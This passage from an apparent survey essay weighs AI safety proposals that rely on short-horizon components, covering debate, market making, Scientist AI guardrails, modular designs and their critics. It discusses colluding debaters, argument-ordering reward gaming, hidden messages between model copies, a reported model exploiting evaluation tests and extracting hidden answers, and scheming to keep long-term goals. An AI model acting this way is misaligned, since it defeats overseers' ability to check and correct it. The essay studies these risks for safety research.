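Another reader calculated that picking one proposal out of four billion conveys only 32 bits, or four bytes, about what people want, whereas the proposal itself contains thousands of bytes. For the bridge, picking one of 1,024 designs conveys 10 bits. The reader recommended repeated feedback instead. If the council compared the designs in 512 pairs and the proposing models learned from each comparison, the council could convey up to 512 bits. That would produce a bridge closer to what the council wants, but each comparison would also teach the models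 what the council finds appealing.

### Debate and market making

The council also needs a way to judge work that it doesn't fully understand. One proposed method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human judge decides who wins. The judge may not be able to find a flaw in an argument without help, but the opposing system has a reason to point it out.

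Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, gave an example of how much this could help in a comment under *AI safety via market making*. The task is to add up a long list of numbers, and each argument may only claim that two numbers have a certain sum. Suppose the list has 1,024 numbers. One debater states the total and the sum of each half. If the total is wrong, either the two sums don't add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one half's sum is wrong. The opponent picks that half, and the first debater must split it the same way. After ten rounds they reach a single number, which the judge can look up in the list. The judge has checked about ten small claims instead of doing 1,023 additions.

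Hubinger's market making uses two models. The predictor estimates what a person will finally conclude about a question, such as a 60% chance that they will answer yes. The adversary then offers an argument that shifts this estimate as far as possible in either direction. The predictor makes a new estimate, and the two models repeat the process until no argument changes it. The developers discard the adversary and keep the predictor, which should then estimate what a person would think after hearing every relevant argument. Hubinger compares the predictor to a market price and the adversary to a trader who profits by moving it.

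Shah objected that market making would be less powerful than debate. The person in market making has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments without trusting whoever made them, so adding up the list would take all 1,023 additions. A debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better.

The two designs require different horizons because they give rewards at different times. A debater receives its reward when the judge gives a verdict, so it must plan ahead within the debate. An early claim may be useful only because of the reply it allows later. The debater's horizon should therefore cover only one debate. The adversary in market making receives a separate reward for each shift, so it never needs to plan beyond its current argument.

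Hubinger warns that debaters that look beyond the current debate may behave well in training in order to act differently once people rely on them. They might also cooperate with each other. *non myopia stories* compares a series of debates to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other once but both can do better by cooperating over many rounds. Suppose that exposing a rival's lie earns a debater 1 point now but makes people trust both systems less, so each loses 2 points later. A debater that optimizes only for the current debate exposes the lie, while one that counts the later loss expects 1 − 2 = −1 and stays silent. This requires some shared interest, because if one debater's gain is always the other's equal loss, cooperation cannot earn them both more reward.

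In market making, looking ahead can distort the order of the arguments. Suppose a predictor starts at 50% on whether a drug works, and the adversary's reward at each step is the size of the shift in that estimate. The adversary knows that a small trial succeeded but was badly run, and that a large trial also succeeded. With a per-step horizon, it presents both successes together and moves the estimate to 95%, earning 0.45. It then mentions the flaw in the small trial, which now matters little, and earns 0.05 as the estimate falls to 90%.

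A far-sighted adversary reveals the small trial first (moving the predictor from 50% to 80%), then the flaw (back to 50%), and the large trial last (50% to 90%). It earns 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0, twice as much as before. The predictor ends at 90% either way, but if the developers stop after two steps, the far-sighted adversary leaves it at 50%.

An adversary with a short horizon may still lie, since a lie may cause the largest shift. Hubinger hopes that the adversary will expose its own lies at the next step, because that also causes a large shift and the adversary has no reason to protect its earlier arguments. The predictor should then learn that lies don't affect the final conclusion and stop reacting to them. This only works for lies that somebody can expose to the person's satisfaction. The predictor also needs a short horizon, because its answer can influence what people conclude. Otherwise,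 it might learn to make forecasts that come true because people read them.

### A predictor that checks other systems

Debate and market making still train their models to win or persuade. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a component called Scientist AI that doesn't try to achieve anything. The paper's co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Michael Cohen, who also designed BoMAI.

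Scientist AI combines a world model, which produces theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions. Bengio and colleagues propose using it to help human scientists, to guard against dangerous actions by other AI systems, and eventually to help build more capable systems safely. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability exceeds a limit set by people.

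Suppose an AI system managing the bridge project proposes to pour a foundation this week. The theory that best fits the survey is that the riverbed is solid clay, in which case the risk of collapse is 0.1%. Another theory, with a probability of 10%, is that there is a layer of sand underneath, which would raise the risk to 20%. A guardrail that trusted only the best theory would report 0.1%. One that uses both reports

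0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209,

or about 2%. If the town accepts at most 1%, the guardrail blocks the action until someone drills a test hole.

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to expect Scientist AI to stay free of goals. Its training objective is fixed and doesn't depend on what its answers do in the world, so influencing events doesn't help it meet that objective. People can also ask it to predict what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. For example, it could forecast an election as if nobody would read the forecast, as the counterfactual oracle would.

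They also expect more computing power to make the system safer. The training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computation should bring the system closer to it. They contrast this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computation. Scientist AI also learns to explain what people do instead of imitating it. An imitator may reproduce the lies in its training data, but an explainer should treat a lie as an event with a cause, such as the speaker's wish to avoid blame. It could then predict what a deceptive agent will do without becoming deceptive itself.

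The argument about the best solution is strongest for an ideal system. A real one has limited computing power and will only approximate the correct probabilities, so its safety also depends on the kinds of errors it makes. Yudkowsky's objection to tool AI is also relevant, because a system that cannot examine every theory needs some way to choose which ones to pursue. *non myopia stories* raises the possibility that models which simulate far-sighted people may adopt their long-term goals. A good predictor of human behaviour must represent such goals in some form, and the proposal depends on keeping them separate from whatever produces the answers.

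A guardrail could also fail without having any goals. If it wrongly passes 1% of harmful actions, and an agent can submit 100 different ones, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

assuming that the errors are independent. People would therefore have to limit repeated attempts or treat a series of refusals as a warning. Predictions about a world in which the guardrail has no effect won't help with this, because the agent's later attempts depend on its earlier refusals.

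Bengio and colleagues make their case without equations and present a research plan rather than a working system. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to develop the design.

### Loose connections and frequent resets

Systems engineering provides a different reason to divide up the work. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in some technologies, however careful the operators are. The risk is greatest when a system's parts interact in hard-to-predict ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one quickly affects the next. In a loosely coupled system, there is time to notice the fault and replace the part.

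The bridge project is loosely coupled if each component delivers a finished document and stops. A wrong flood estimate then stays in a report, where an engineer may catch it. If the components exchanged numbers continuously and ordered materials immediately, the steel might arrive before anyone noticed the mistake.

Frequent resets use the same idea. The operators let a component work for a limited time, clear its memory and give the unfinished job to a fresh copy. Microsoft did something similar in February 2023, when it limited Bing chatbot sessions to five turns after the chatbot had threatened users in long conversations. Resets could also interrupt a harmful plan. For example, a component that offered a supplier a bribe on Monday would not remember the offer when the reply came on Wednesday.

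This protection is limited because clearing the memory doesn't change the model. If training gave the model a harmful goal, each fresh copy has the same goal and may arrive at the same plan. One copy could also pass the plan to the next through the notes it leaves. People can inspect the notes but might miss a hidden message like the ones in the MONA loan experiment. Replacing or retraining the model would be more thorough but much more expensive.

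General-purpose models have also weakened the argument for modular systems. When Drexler published his report in 2019, he could point to separate systems for vision, speech and planning. A single large language model can now translate, write software and criticise an engineering plan. Developers have less reason to build a narrow model for each task, so they can't rely on a component being able to do only its assigned task.

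Drexler replies that his framework divides up roles, and that one very capable model could fill any or all of them. In a later article on "role architectures", he argues that language models suit this approach because they can readily play many roles. But safety then depends much more on what each copy can access, what it remembers and how it earns reward. A model that drafts the bridge contract may also know how to break into the supplier's computers, and only the limits around it would prevent it from doing so.

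Using one model everywhere also makes the checks less independent. If three critics each miss 10% of serious flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, a serious flaw has a 0.1% chance of getting past all three. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, that chance could be close to 10%. Drexler considers diversity essential to independent checks, so developers would need critics with different training as well as different instructions.

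*Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* defends the use of general models in limited roles by arguing that current systems apply their intelligence when someone prompts them or gives them a role. This is a default that developers can change by training the same models on long projects and rewarding them for the final result.

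## The case against relying on limited components

In the bridge project, the bridge should last a hundred years, although each component plans only as far as its own drawing or report. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that such a distant result requires far-sighted planning somewhere in the architecture, and that hiding this planning among short-sighted parts doesn't make it safe. Gwern argues that people will abandon limited systems anyway, because less limited ones work better.

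### Distant results and the planning behind them

In 2021 Hubinger outlined a way AI alignment might succeed. The first step was to work out what a capable but short-sighted system would look like, so that developers would know what to aim for in training. Yudkowsky replied that this step was like belling the cat, after the fable in which the mice agree that a bell on the cat would keep them safe, but no mouse can put it there.

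Yudkowsky thought it mattered little whether the parts of an AI system were short-sighted, because the far-sightedness lies in the work that the whole system does. A system meant to carry out a pivotal act, for example, might have to design a "medium-strong nanosystem", a machine with molecule-sized parts. The design would be good only if the machine did the right things for hours and days after somebody switched it on. Similarly, he argued, a computer can plan even though its transistors contain no model of the future.

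A reader summarised this as a kind of conservation law, and Yudkowsky endorsed the summary. According to the summary, if a system's plans produce chosen results far in the future, the system must have reasoned about those results. Either some component is far-sighted, or the short-sighted components together form a far-sighted planner.

Some arithmetic makes the law plausible. Suppose a plan has 20 steps with two options at each, and only one of the 2²⁰ combinations reaches the goal. A system that guessed would succeed about once in a million attempts, so a system that succeeds nearly every time must be using information about where the steps lead. In the bridge project, this information comes from the flood simulation, the repair estimates and the council's judgement, so the project as a whole does plan a century ahead.

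### Hubinger's reply

Hubinger agreed with the summary but said it didn't apply to his proposal, because he was proposing a single powerful model that could reason as far ahead as it needed to, not a collection of short-sighted reasoners. The limit would apply only to the model's objective, which would concern the action it produces rather than the action's later effects.

His example uses HCH, an imagined arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. The model's objective is to match HCH's answer as closely as possible. If HCH would answer with a ten-year plan, the model needs the foresight to work out that plan. But the plan's success doesn't affect how well the model meets its objective, so the model would have no reason to bribe an official who might block the plan.

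The model might still have an incentive to get more computing power to imitate HCH better. Hubinger thinks developers can remove this incentive by scoring only the model's action and giving the model a stable concept of where its action ends and the world begins. He cites the decision theory LCDT as proof that such a system is possible, though he doesn't expect the final design to look much like it.

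Hubinger also suspects that imitating HCH would be too weak for a pivotal act. A stronger objective would be to output the hypothesis with the highest value of

(HCH's prior probability for the hypothesis) × (the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true).

Suppose the bridge has begun to sink. HCH gives a prior of 0.6 to a fault in the concrete, which would produce the observed measurements with probability 0.1. It gives a prior of 0.2 to a layer of sand, which would produce them with probability 0.5. Multiplying the two numbers gives a score of 0.06 for the concrete and 0.10 for the sand, so the model answers "sand". The scores depend on present evidence, so nothing that happens after the answer can change them.

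Other readers developed the objection in ways that Yudkowsky may not share. One suggested that short-sightedness is a property of problems, so a short-sighted system can't solve a problem that inherently requires looking far ahead. Hubinger agreed that a pivotal act is such a problem but said a short-sighted model could still solve it. Another reader, guessing at Yudkowsky's view, argued that a model that accurately imitates a far-sighted planner will also copy its willingness to deceive, while a model too crude to copy the deception will probably fail to copy the planning too. Hubinger answered that the model should imitate something that wouldn't deceive anyone. He thinks HCH meets this condition, and that the reason to imitate it is that it is far too inefficient to run directly.

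Yudkowsky objected that imitations would not be accurate enough. He expected the world to end many years before anyone could make faithful copies of a trustworthy person and put many of them to work. He wrote that imperfect copies doing vast amounts of work would be lethal. Hubinger agreed that this counts against simple imitation, where training may produce a model that behaves like the person while pursuing some other objective. His own plan requires a model whose actual objective is to imitate, and he accepted that developers would still have to find out how to train one.

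Both men accept that something has to reason about distant results. They disagree about whether a system can do so without also pursuing those results. The comparison with transistors doesn't settle this, because it concerns where the reasoning happens and not what motivates it. But even if Hubinger is right, people will carry out the plans, so a plan can do harm whether or not the component that wrote it pursues the outcome. If breaking into a rival's computers would help reach the goal, a search for successful plans may well produce one that includes that step.

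### Plans that an overseer can check

Carlsmith gives Yudkowsky's argument some weight, but less than Yudkowsky or his MIRI colleague Nate Soares do. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI system could find a way, but it cares only about the reward for its immediate suggestion, and it is too weak to seize control of that reward. If the person can recognise a good next step, the system's best way to earn reward is to suggest good steps. The person then gets skilled planning toward a goal a year away, even though the system cares only about immediate reward.

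MONA relies on the same ability in its overseer and performs worse where the overseer lacks it. Carlsmith also lists several ways his reply could fail. The most important tasks may be too hard to check. Developers may not know how to build a system that cares only about the short term, and somebody could easily turn such a system into a long-term planner. It may also lose out to systems trained directly on long-term goals.

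His reply works well for a space mission. A probe will take seven years to reach Saturn and will pass close to planets four times on the way to gain speed. If engineers consider 1,000 possible dates for each pass, there are a trillion combinations. Finding a good one is hard, but the engineers can check one fairly easily by calculating the path from the laws of motion and seeing whether the probe arrives with enough fuel. They can reward the component the same day, so it doesn't need a goal that depends on the probe reaching Saturn. The plan is only a list of dates and engine burns, which leaves little room to hide anything else.

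School reform is much harder to check. A government wants to raise the incomes that today's pupils will earn at forty, but it cannot calculate which reform will do that. Reviewers can only judge how convincing each plan is. Suppose one plan has a 50% chance of working and the reviewers estimate 40%, while another has a 20% chance but is argued so well that they estimate 60%. A component rewarded according to the reviewers' estimates will write the second plan. The government could instead base the reward on test scores after a year, which it can check, but the component would then plan to raise those scores rather than the pupils' later incomes.

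Carlsmith points out that this kind of failure produces plans that look good and don't work, which is better than plans designed to give an AI system control. This is a real advantage of short-sighted components, but a plan can be dangerous without being designed to be. The well-argued reform might put a single automated system in charge of every school because reviewers find that efficient. The government would then hand over a great deal of control, even though the component that proposed the reform had no goal of giving control to any system.

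The strength of Carlsmith's reply therefore depends on which tasks matter most. He thinks a lot of safety research is easy enough to check, including finding bugs, running short experiments, testing security and drafting papers under supervision. Yudkowsky's preferred example, the nanosystem, may be too hard to check.

Recent tests suggest that AI systems are not yet good substitutes for human judgement in hard cases. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published an update to its tests in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty et al., *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of the results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse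 than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

Even automatic checks need protection from the models they check. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Carlsmith's assumption that the system can't seize control of its reward is therefore hard to satisfy. For the space mission, the engineers would have to prevent the component from accessing the program that calculates the path.

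### Gwern on acting and learning

A tool limited to planning may recommend that it be allowed to act. *Tools want to become agents* describes a tool that must find the best plan within its owner's resources. These include the AI system itself, which may be cleverer and faster than anyone else available, so the best plan may be to let the system carry out the work as an agent.

Gwern reaches a similar conclusion by considering what customers want. A driver wants to reach a destination, and directions are only a substitute for that. An investor would rather have a program that makes money than excellent advice about a share price that will change in a few microseconds.

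People also slow the work down. If a person's review takes a fraction h of the original time and the AI system's share of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster. Consider a report that takes an hour, with 54 minutes of work by an AI system and 6 minutes of human review, so that h is 0.1. If the system becomes ten times faster, the report takes 5.4 + 6 = 11.4 minutes. The review was a tenth of the time and is now more than half of it. However fast the system gets, the report can never take less than 6 minutes, so the incentive to drop the review keeps growing.

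Human review may also become less useful. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. From around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square, and people now mainly prepare openings. Users who rely on a system for long enough can lose the skill needed to correct it.

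Gwern's less familiar claim is that agents also learn better, because choosing what to look at is a kind of action. A laboratory might want to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material cracks. If it tests samples at random temperatures, it needs roughly a thousand tests to find it to within about a degree. If it starts at 500 and then tries 250 or 750, depending on the result, each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests are enough (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Gwern finds the same advantage in systems that choose their own training examples, decide how long to think about a question, or adjust their own design. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself.

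He adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent that does nothing except answer questions is a tool, so an agent can behave like one whenever acting doesn't help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile.

This last assumption is a problem for short-horizon components. The first temperature test only provides information that becomes useful later, so a component with a discount factor of 0 has no reason of its own to run it. An overseer can give it one by approving of informative tests, as in MONA. The component is then at a disadvantage only when the overseer can't tell which tests are informative.

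Gwern's argument is strongest against tools that only display answers. A MONA agent can act, and so can a component with access to a few carefully chosen controls. A critic of Gwern's who works in high-frequency trading observed that trading programs are among the most autonomous AI systems in use but can take only a narrow range of actions. The critic also noted that choosing training examples is far from full autonomy. If most of the learning advantage comes from harmless choices like these, developers could keep it without giving a component much freedom in the outside world.

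Training on distant results is also slow, since a company that wanted to train a model on annual profit would have to wait a year for each result. Carlsmith thinks this may push developers toward agents assembled from trained models but not trained on the final outcome. Developers could also reward a model now for behaviour that people expect to pay off later. Competition may therefore favour short training episodes even for very long tasks, although developers who choose this route may be hoping to produce a model with long-term goals.

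### Measurements of long tasks

METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It doesn't measure how far into the future the model's objective extends. A model with a 16-hour time horizon might be working for a reward at each step or for a goal that lies years away.

Time horizons have increased steeply. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that by November models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal, who relies on a report in The Information, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.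 At that rate, the time horizon grows about tenfold a year.

The estimates are much less precise than this trend suggests. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in its earlier collection were meant to take 16 hours or more, as The Decoder (2026) notes in *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating, and METR trusted neither figure. The November update added longer tasks, but its full title still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

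Critics also doubt how much the tasks resemble ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites differences that METR itself lists. In METR's original collection, a computer scored every task, no task involved other agents, and few tasks punished mistakes or required careful use of limited resources. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which models handle much shorter tasks than the extrapolations predict. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that models could do with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. Naam had much less data on Anthropic.

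These criticisms weaken the case that agents can already replace people on long projects, but not Gwern's claim about the direction of change, since even Naam's figures show improvement.

METR has also compared the costs of AI agents and people, which bears more directly on Gwern's economic argument. *METR introduces a new metric* (The Decoder, 2026) describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR used a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

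Six AI models then worked on the problem alone, with up to $10,000 each. The two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so people were still the better choice for larger budgets. This is one unusual task that people had already optimised heavily, and newer models may do better. The test also compares agents with people, whereas the dispute about limited components is over how agents compare with people helped by limited AI systems.

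### What developers build and what customers accept

Developers want models that can handle long tasks. The Indian Express, in *How do you measure an AI boom?*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's time-horizon scores. In late 2025, Anthropic said its model could work alone for more than 30 hours on building a workplace chat application (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). Rodriguez adds that a company which hands more of its coding and experiments to AI gets its next model sooner, and that model can then do more of the work. METR (2026) therefore focused on difficult, long tasks when it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release, to judge whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic.

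In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that companies are trying to build agents because users want them. They also argue that developers can't keep AI systems docile just by wanting to, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. On this view, competition for better results would itself produce the far-sighted systems that Yudkowsky worries about.

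Carlsmith expects similar demand because people and institutions have long-term objectives, such as running factories. Some of that demand comes from safety work. In his later work on scheming, Carlsmith points out that developers want a model to refuse to help with a bomb that nobody will set off for ten years. But a short-horizon component can learn to refuse if its overseer disapproves of such help today, so good long-term behaviour doesn't always require a component with long-term goals.

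Anthropic's experience suggests that, at least for now, people can stay closely involved without giving up large gains. From August to October 2026, METR examined the company's internal data. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, although it was very unsure of this figure and Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence from the public version.

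Anthropic's staff told METR that their research advanced mainly with AI as an assistant rather than through fully autonomous contributions. So most of the gain seems to have come while people still directed the work, which is closer to Drexler's picture than to Gwern's. But METR also saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. An assistant also isn't necessarily a limited component, since it may work for hours with broad access to a company's computers.

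Outside the AI companies, customers are more hesitant. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a May 2026 issue of the newsletter Faster, Please, argues that a new record for autonomy won't by itself persuade American businesses to hand over control. Gwern acknowledges that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once might slow or stop adoption. The trading programs show that an industry can give systems great autonomy while narrowly limiting their actions, though those limits don't restrict how far ahead a system looks. Demand for long-horizon ability is therefore well established, but there is much weaker evidence that customers will insist on systems without limits on their actions.

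### Tests that could settle the disputes

A test of Yudkowsky's argument would need long-range problems whose outcomes the experimenters know and the overseers don't. Simulated companies or economies could provide them. The experimenters would train a component on the overseers' immediate approval, then carry out its plans in the simulation and vary how much the overseers could check. Carlsmith's reply would gain support if the plans worked much better than the overseers' own, even when the overseers could check only part of each plan. If the advantage disappeared once checking became difficult, short-sighted components would be useful only for problems like the route to Saturn.

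The experimenters should also count the steps that gain money, access or influence beyond what the task requires, and compare them with those in plans from a model trained on final outcomes. If both models proposed such steps equally often, limiting a component's goals would have made its plans no safer. That result would not show whether the component had long-term goals, which depends on what training actually produces.

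Developers could test Gwern's argument by giving the same model and budget to two teams working on projects that last several weeks. One team would let the model act alone. The other would divide the work among components with short horizons and narrow access, and people would choose between their proposals. The comparison should include the cost of human review and of any accidents, and cover work that needs judgement as well as work that a computer can score. Developers would have to repeat it with each new generation of models, because Gwern predicts that the unrestricted agent's advantage will grow. If the advantage stayed at a few percent, a cautious company could accept the limits. If the unrestricted agent finished in a tenth of the time with no more accidents, few companies would keep the limits unless laws or insurers required them.

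## Whether short-horizon training produces short-horizon goals

Cohen and colleagues wrote BoMAI's short horizon into its planning rule, but developers who train a neural network can only choose what to reward. If the network acquires a goal during training, nobody has specified that goal, and even MONA guarantees nothing about it.

### Why the reward leaves the goal open

Training can separate two goals only if they lead to different behaviour. Suppose that whenever a component chooses between actions in training, the one that gives more reward now also leads to more later. For example, one action gives a reward of 2 now and 3 later, and the other gives 1 now and 2 later. With a discount factor of 0, the actions are worth 2 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, they are worth 4.7 and 2.8. The component makes the same choice either way, so we can't tell from any number of such choices how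 much weight it gives to the future.

Xu and Hubinger, in *Open Problems with Myopia*, therefore distinguish short-horizon training from short-horizon cognition. They use "reward" for what the training environment gives an agent and "utility" for what the trained agent tries to maximise. In their toy problem, pressing a button gives the agent 1 in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that maximises only the current episode's reward presses the button, while one that weighs both episodes equally does not, because 1 − 10 = −9. If no such button appears in training, the two agents may have identical training records.

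Leaving the button alone wouldn't prove that an agent has a long horizon, because its goal might be to avoid pressing buttons. Any sequence of actions, including a deceptive one, fits some short-horizon goal. Xu and Hubinger doubt that this matters much in practice, since the troublesome goals seem more complicated than the ones developers usually train for. Still, because a short-horizon goal can fit deceptive behavior, a short horizon alone can't establish that a component is safe.

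*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) asks whether training would tend to produce short-horizon goals or longer-term ones. Carlsmith imagines a model that gets five minutes for each mathematics problem. "Solve this problem" is a natural goal for it to learn, and that goal doesn't imply that a solution stops mattering after five minutes. People often care about events they won't be there to see. But a model that spent its five minutes writing an appeal to future mathematicians would get no reward, and training would weaken whatever led it to do so. Carlsmith adds that a model may measure time in words or simulated steps rather than in minutes, so a limit it learned in those units might not match the episode once it worked in the real world.

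Training thus discourages a distant goal only where pursuing it reduces reward. Developers can look for situations that tempt a model to give up reward for such a goal, and penalise it when it does. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. A model that does understand may earn as much reward as it can so that training doesn't change its distant goal. Carlsmith calls this scheming when the model does it to gain power later. His personal estimate of the probability of scheming is about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than human, has coherent goals, understands its situation and was trained by standard methods on long, varied tasks. He thinks shorter tasks might lower that probability.

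### Learners that play against their own past

All this assumes that short-horizon training at least pushes toward short-horizon behaviour, but *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that it sometimes doesn't. The paper studies systems that change their own future inputs. A news recommender rewarded for predicting clicks can learn to predict better, but it can also make its audience more predictable, for instance by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to guess. The paper calls an incentive "hidden" if the learner doesn't act on it. A discount factor of 0 ought to hide any incentive to change future inputs, because such changes only increase reward later.

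Their test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays each round against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns the learner 1/2 more in the current round, whatever it did in the previous one, while cooperating adds 1 to its reward in the next round. With discount factor γ, the learner should therefore cooperate when γ > 1/2. A learner with γ = 0 should defect, even though always defecting averages −1/2 per round and always cooperating averages 0.

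Each learner had a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues first trained the learners with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes an action more likely the more reward follows it. With γ = 0, the learners almost always ended up defecting, as intended.

The experimenters then added an outer loop of selection called population-based training. Many learners trained side by side, and at regular intervals the program replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. It ranked learners only by their reward in the last round of the interval. The payoffs and the discount factor stayed the same, yet large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when the intervals were short.

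Part of the explanation is that selection can span several rounds, so it favours learners whose earlier cooperation has raised their latest reward. But cooperation also survived when selection took place after every round. Suppose five learners are all cooperating and earning 0. Learner A switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the program copies A over learner B. In the next round, B defects after having cooperated and earns 1/2, but A defects for the second time in a row and earns −1/2, the lowest reward in the group. Defecting gives a learner the highest reward for one round and then one of the lowest, which keeps defectors from taking over.

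Long-range behaviour could also appear without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards it has brought and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. With γ = 0, 10 of 30 Q-learners still cooperated most of the time. A learner that has been cooperating mostly collects the rewards in the bottom row of the table, while one that settles into defecting soon collects −1/2 each round. The estimates for cooperating and defecting can therefore stay almost equal, at about −0.07 in these runs, and cooperation persists. This happened only when the experimenters started the learner with its previous move set to "cooperated" and one artificial memory of a defection that went badly; otherwise, every Q-learner defected.

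As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves learners among copies of the environment. If a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the one that made the sacrifice. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly its original level in most settings, although cooperation could still reach 20% in populations of ten with selection after every round. With swapping, no Q-learner cooperated most of the time.

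Swapping failed in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and changed the audience faster. Swapping made no significant difference to either change. The experimenters think swapping suits only environments that stay alike, whereas the simulated audiences became so different that the best recommendations for one no longer suited another.

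A learner with one adjustable number has no meaningful goals, so these experiments are about the pressure training applies, not what a capable system would come to want. Carlsmith uses them to warn that developers need to examine the details of each training method. From conversations with specialists, he understands that ordinary policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, can confine the pressure to a single episode and may do so by default. These methods reinforce what worked within an episode, but not whatever brought the agent into a favourable episode. He admits to some confusion about the details. A later commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* makes a similar distinction, expecting policy gradients to teach reward-seeking agents to defect and selection among whole policies to allow some collusion.

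Developers can add an outer loop without meaning to. If a company trains 20 versions of a component with one-step rewards, then keeps the version whose customers are happiest after a year, it has selected for effects a year away. The selection pressure is weak, because choosing one of 20 versions conveys only about 4.3 bits of information, but it would grow if the company repeated the process with every generation, starting each from the last winner. Carlsmith expects outer loops in general to matter less than direct training.

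### Language models plan within a text

Most language models first learn to predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. However, training minimises the total penalty for poor predictions over the whole text,

ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃ + …,

where ℓ₁ is the penalty at the first token, and so on. What the model computes at one token remains available to it at later tokens, so adjusting that computation changes the later penalties too. If preparing for a rhyme raises the penalty at the next token by 0.1 but lowers later penalties by 0.3 in total, training favours the preparation.

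During pretraining, a model can compute information that helps it predict later words, but its predictions can't change those words because the text already exists. Predicting a dull word, for example, won't make the next sentence easier to predict. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes the text itself, and a reward at the end reinforces all the words that led to it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found this kind of preparation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They had it continue a rhyme about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed these and inserted a representation of another word there, the second line ended differently. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*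 (2025) contrasts this with improvisation, in which a model writes the line word by word and selects a rhyme only at the end.

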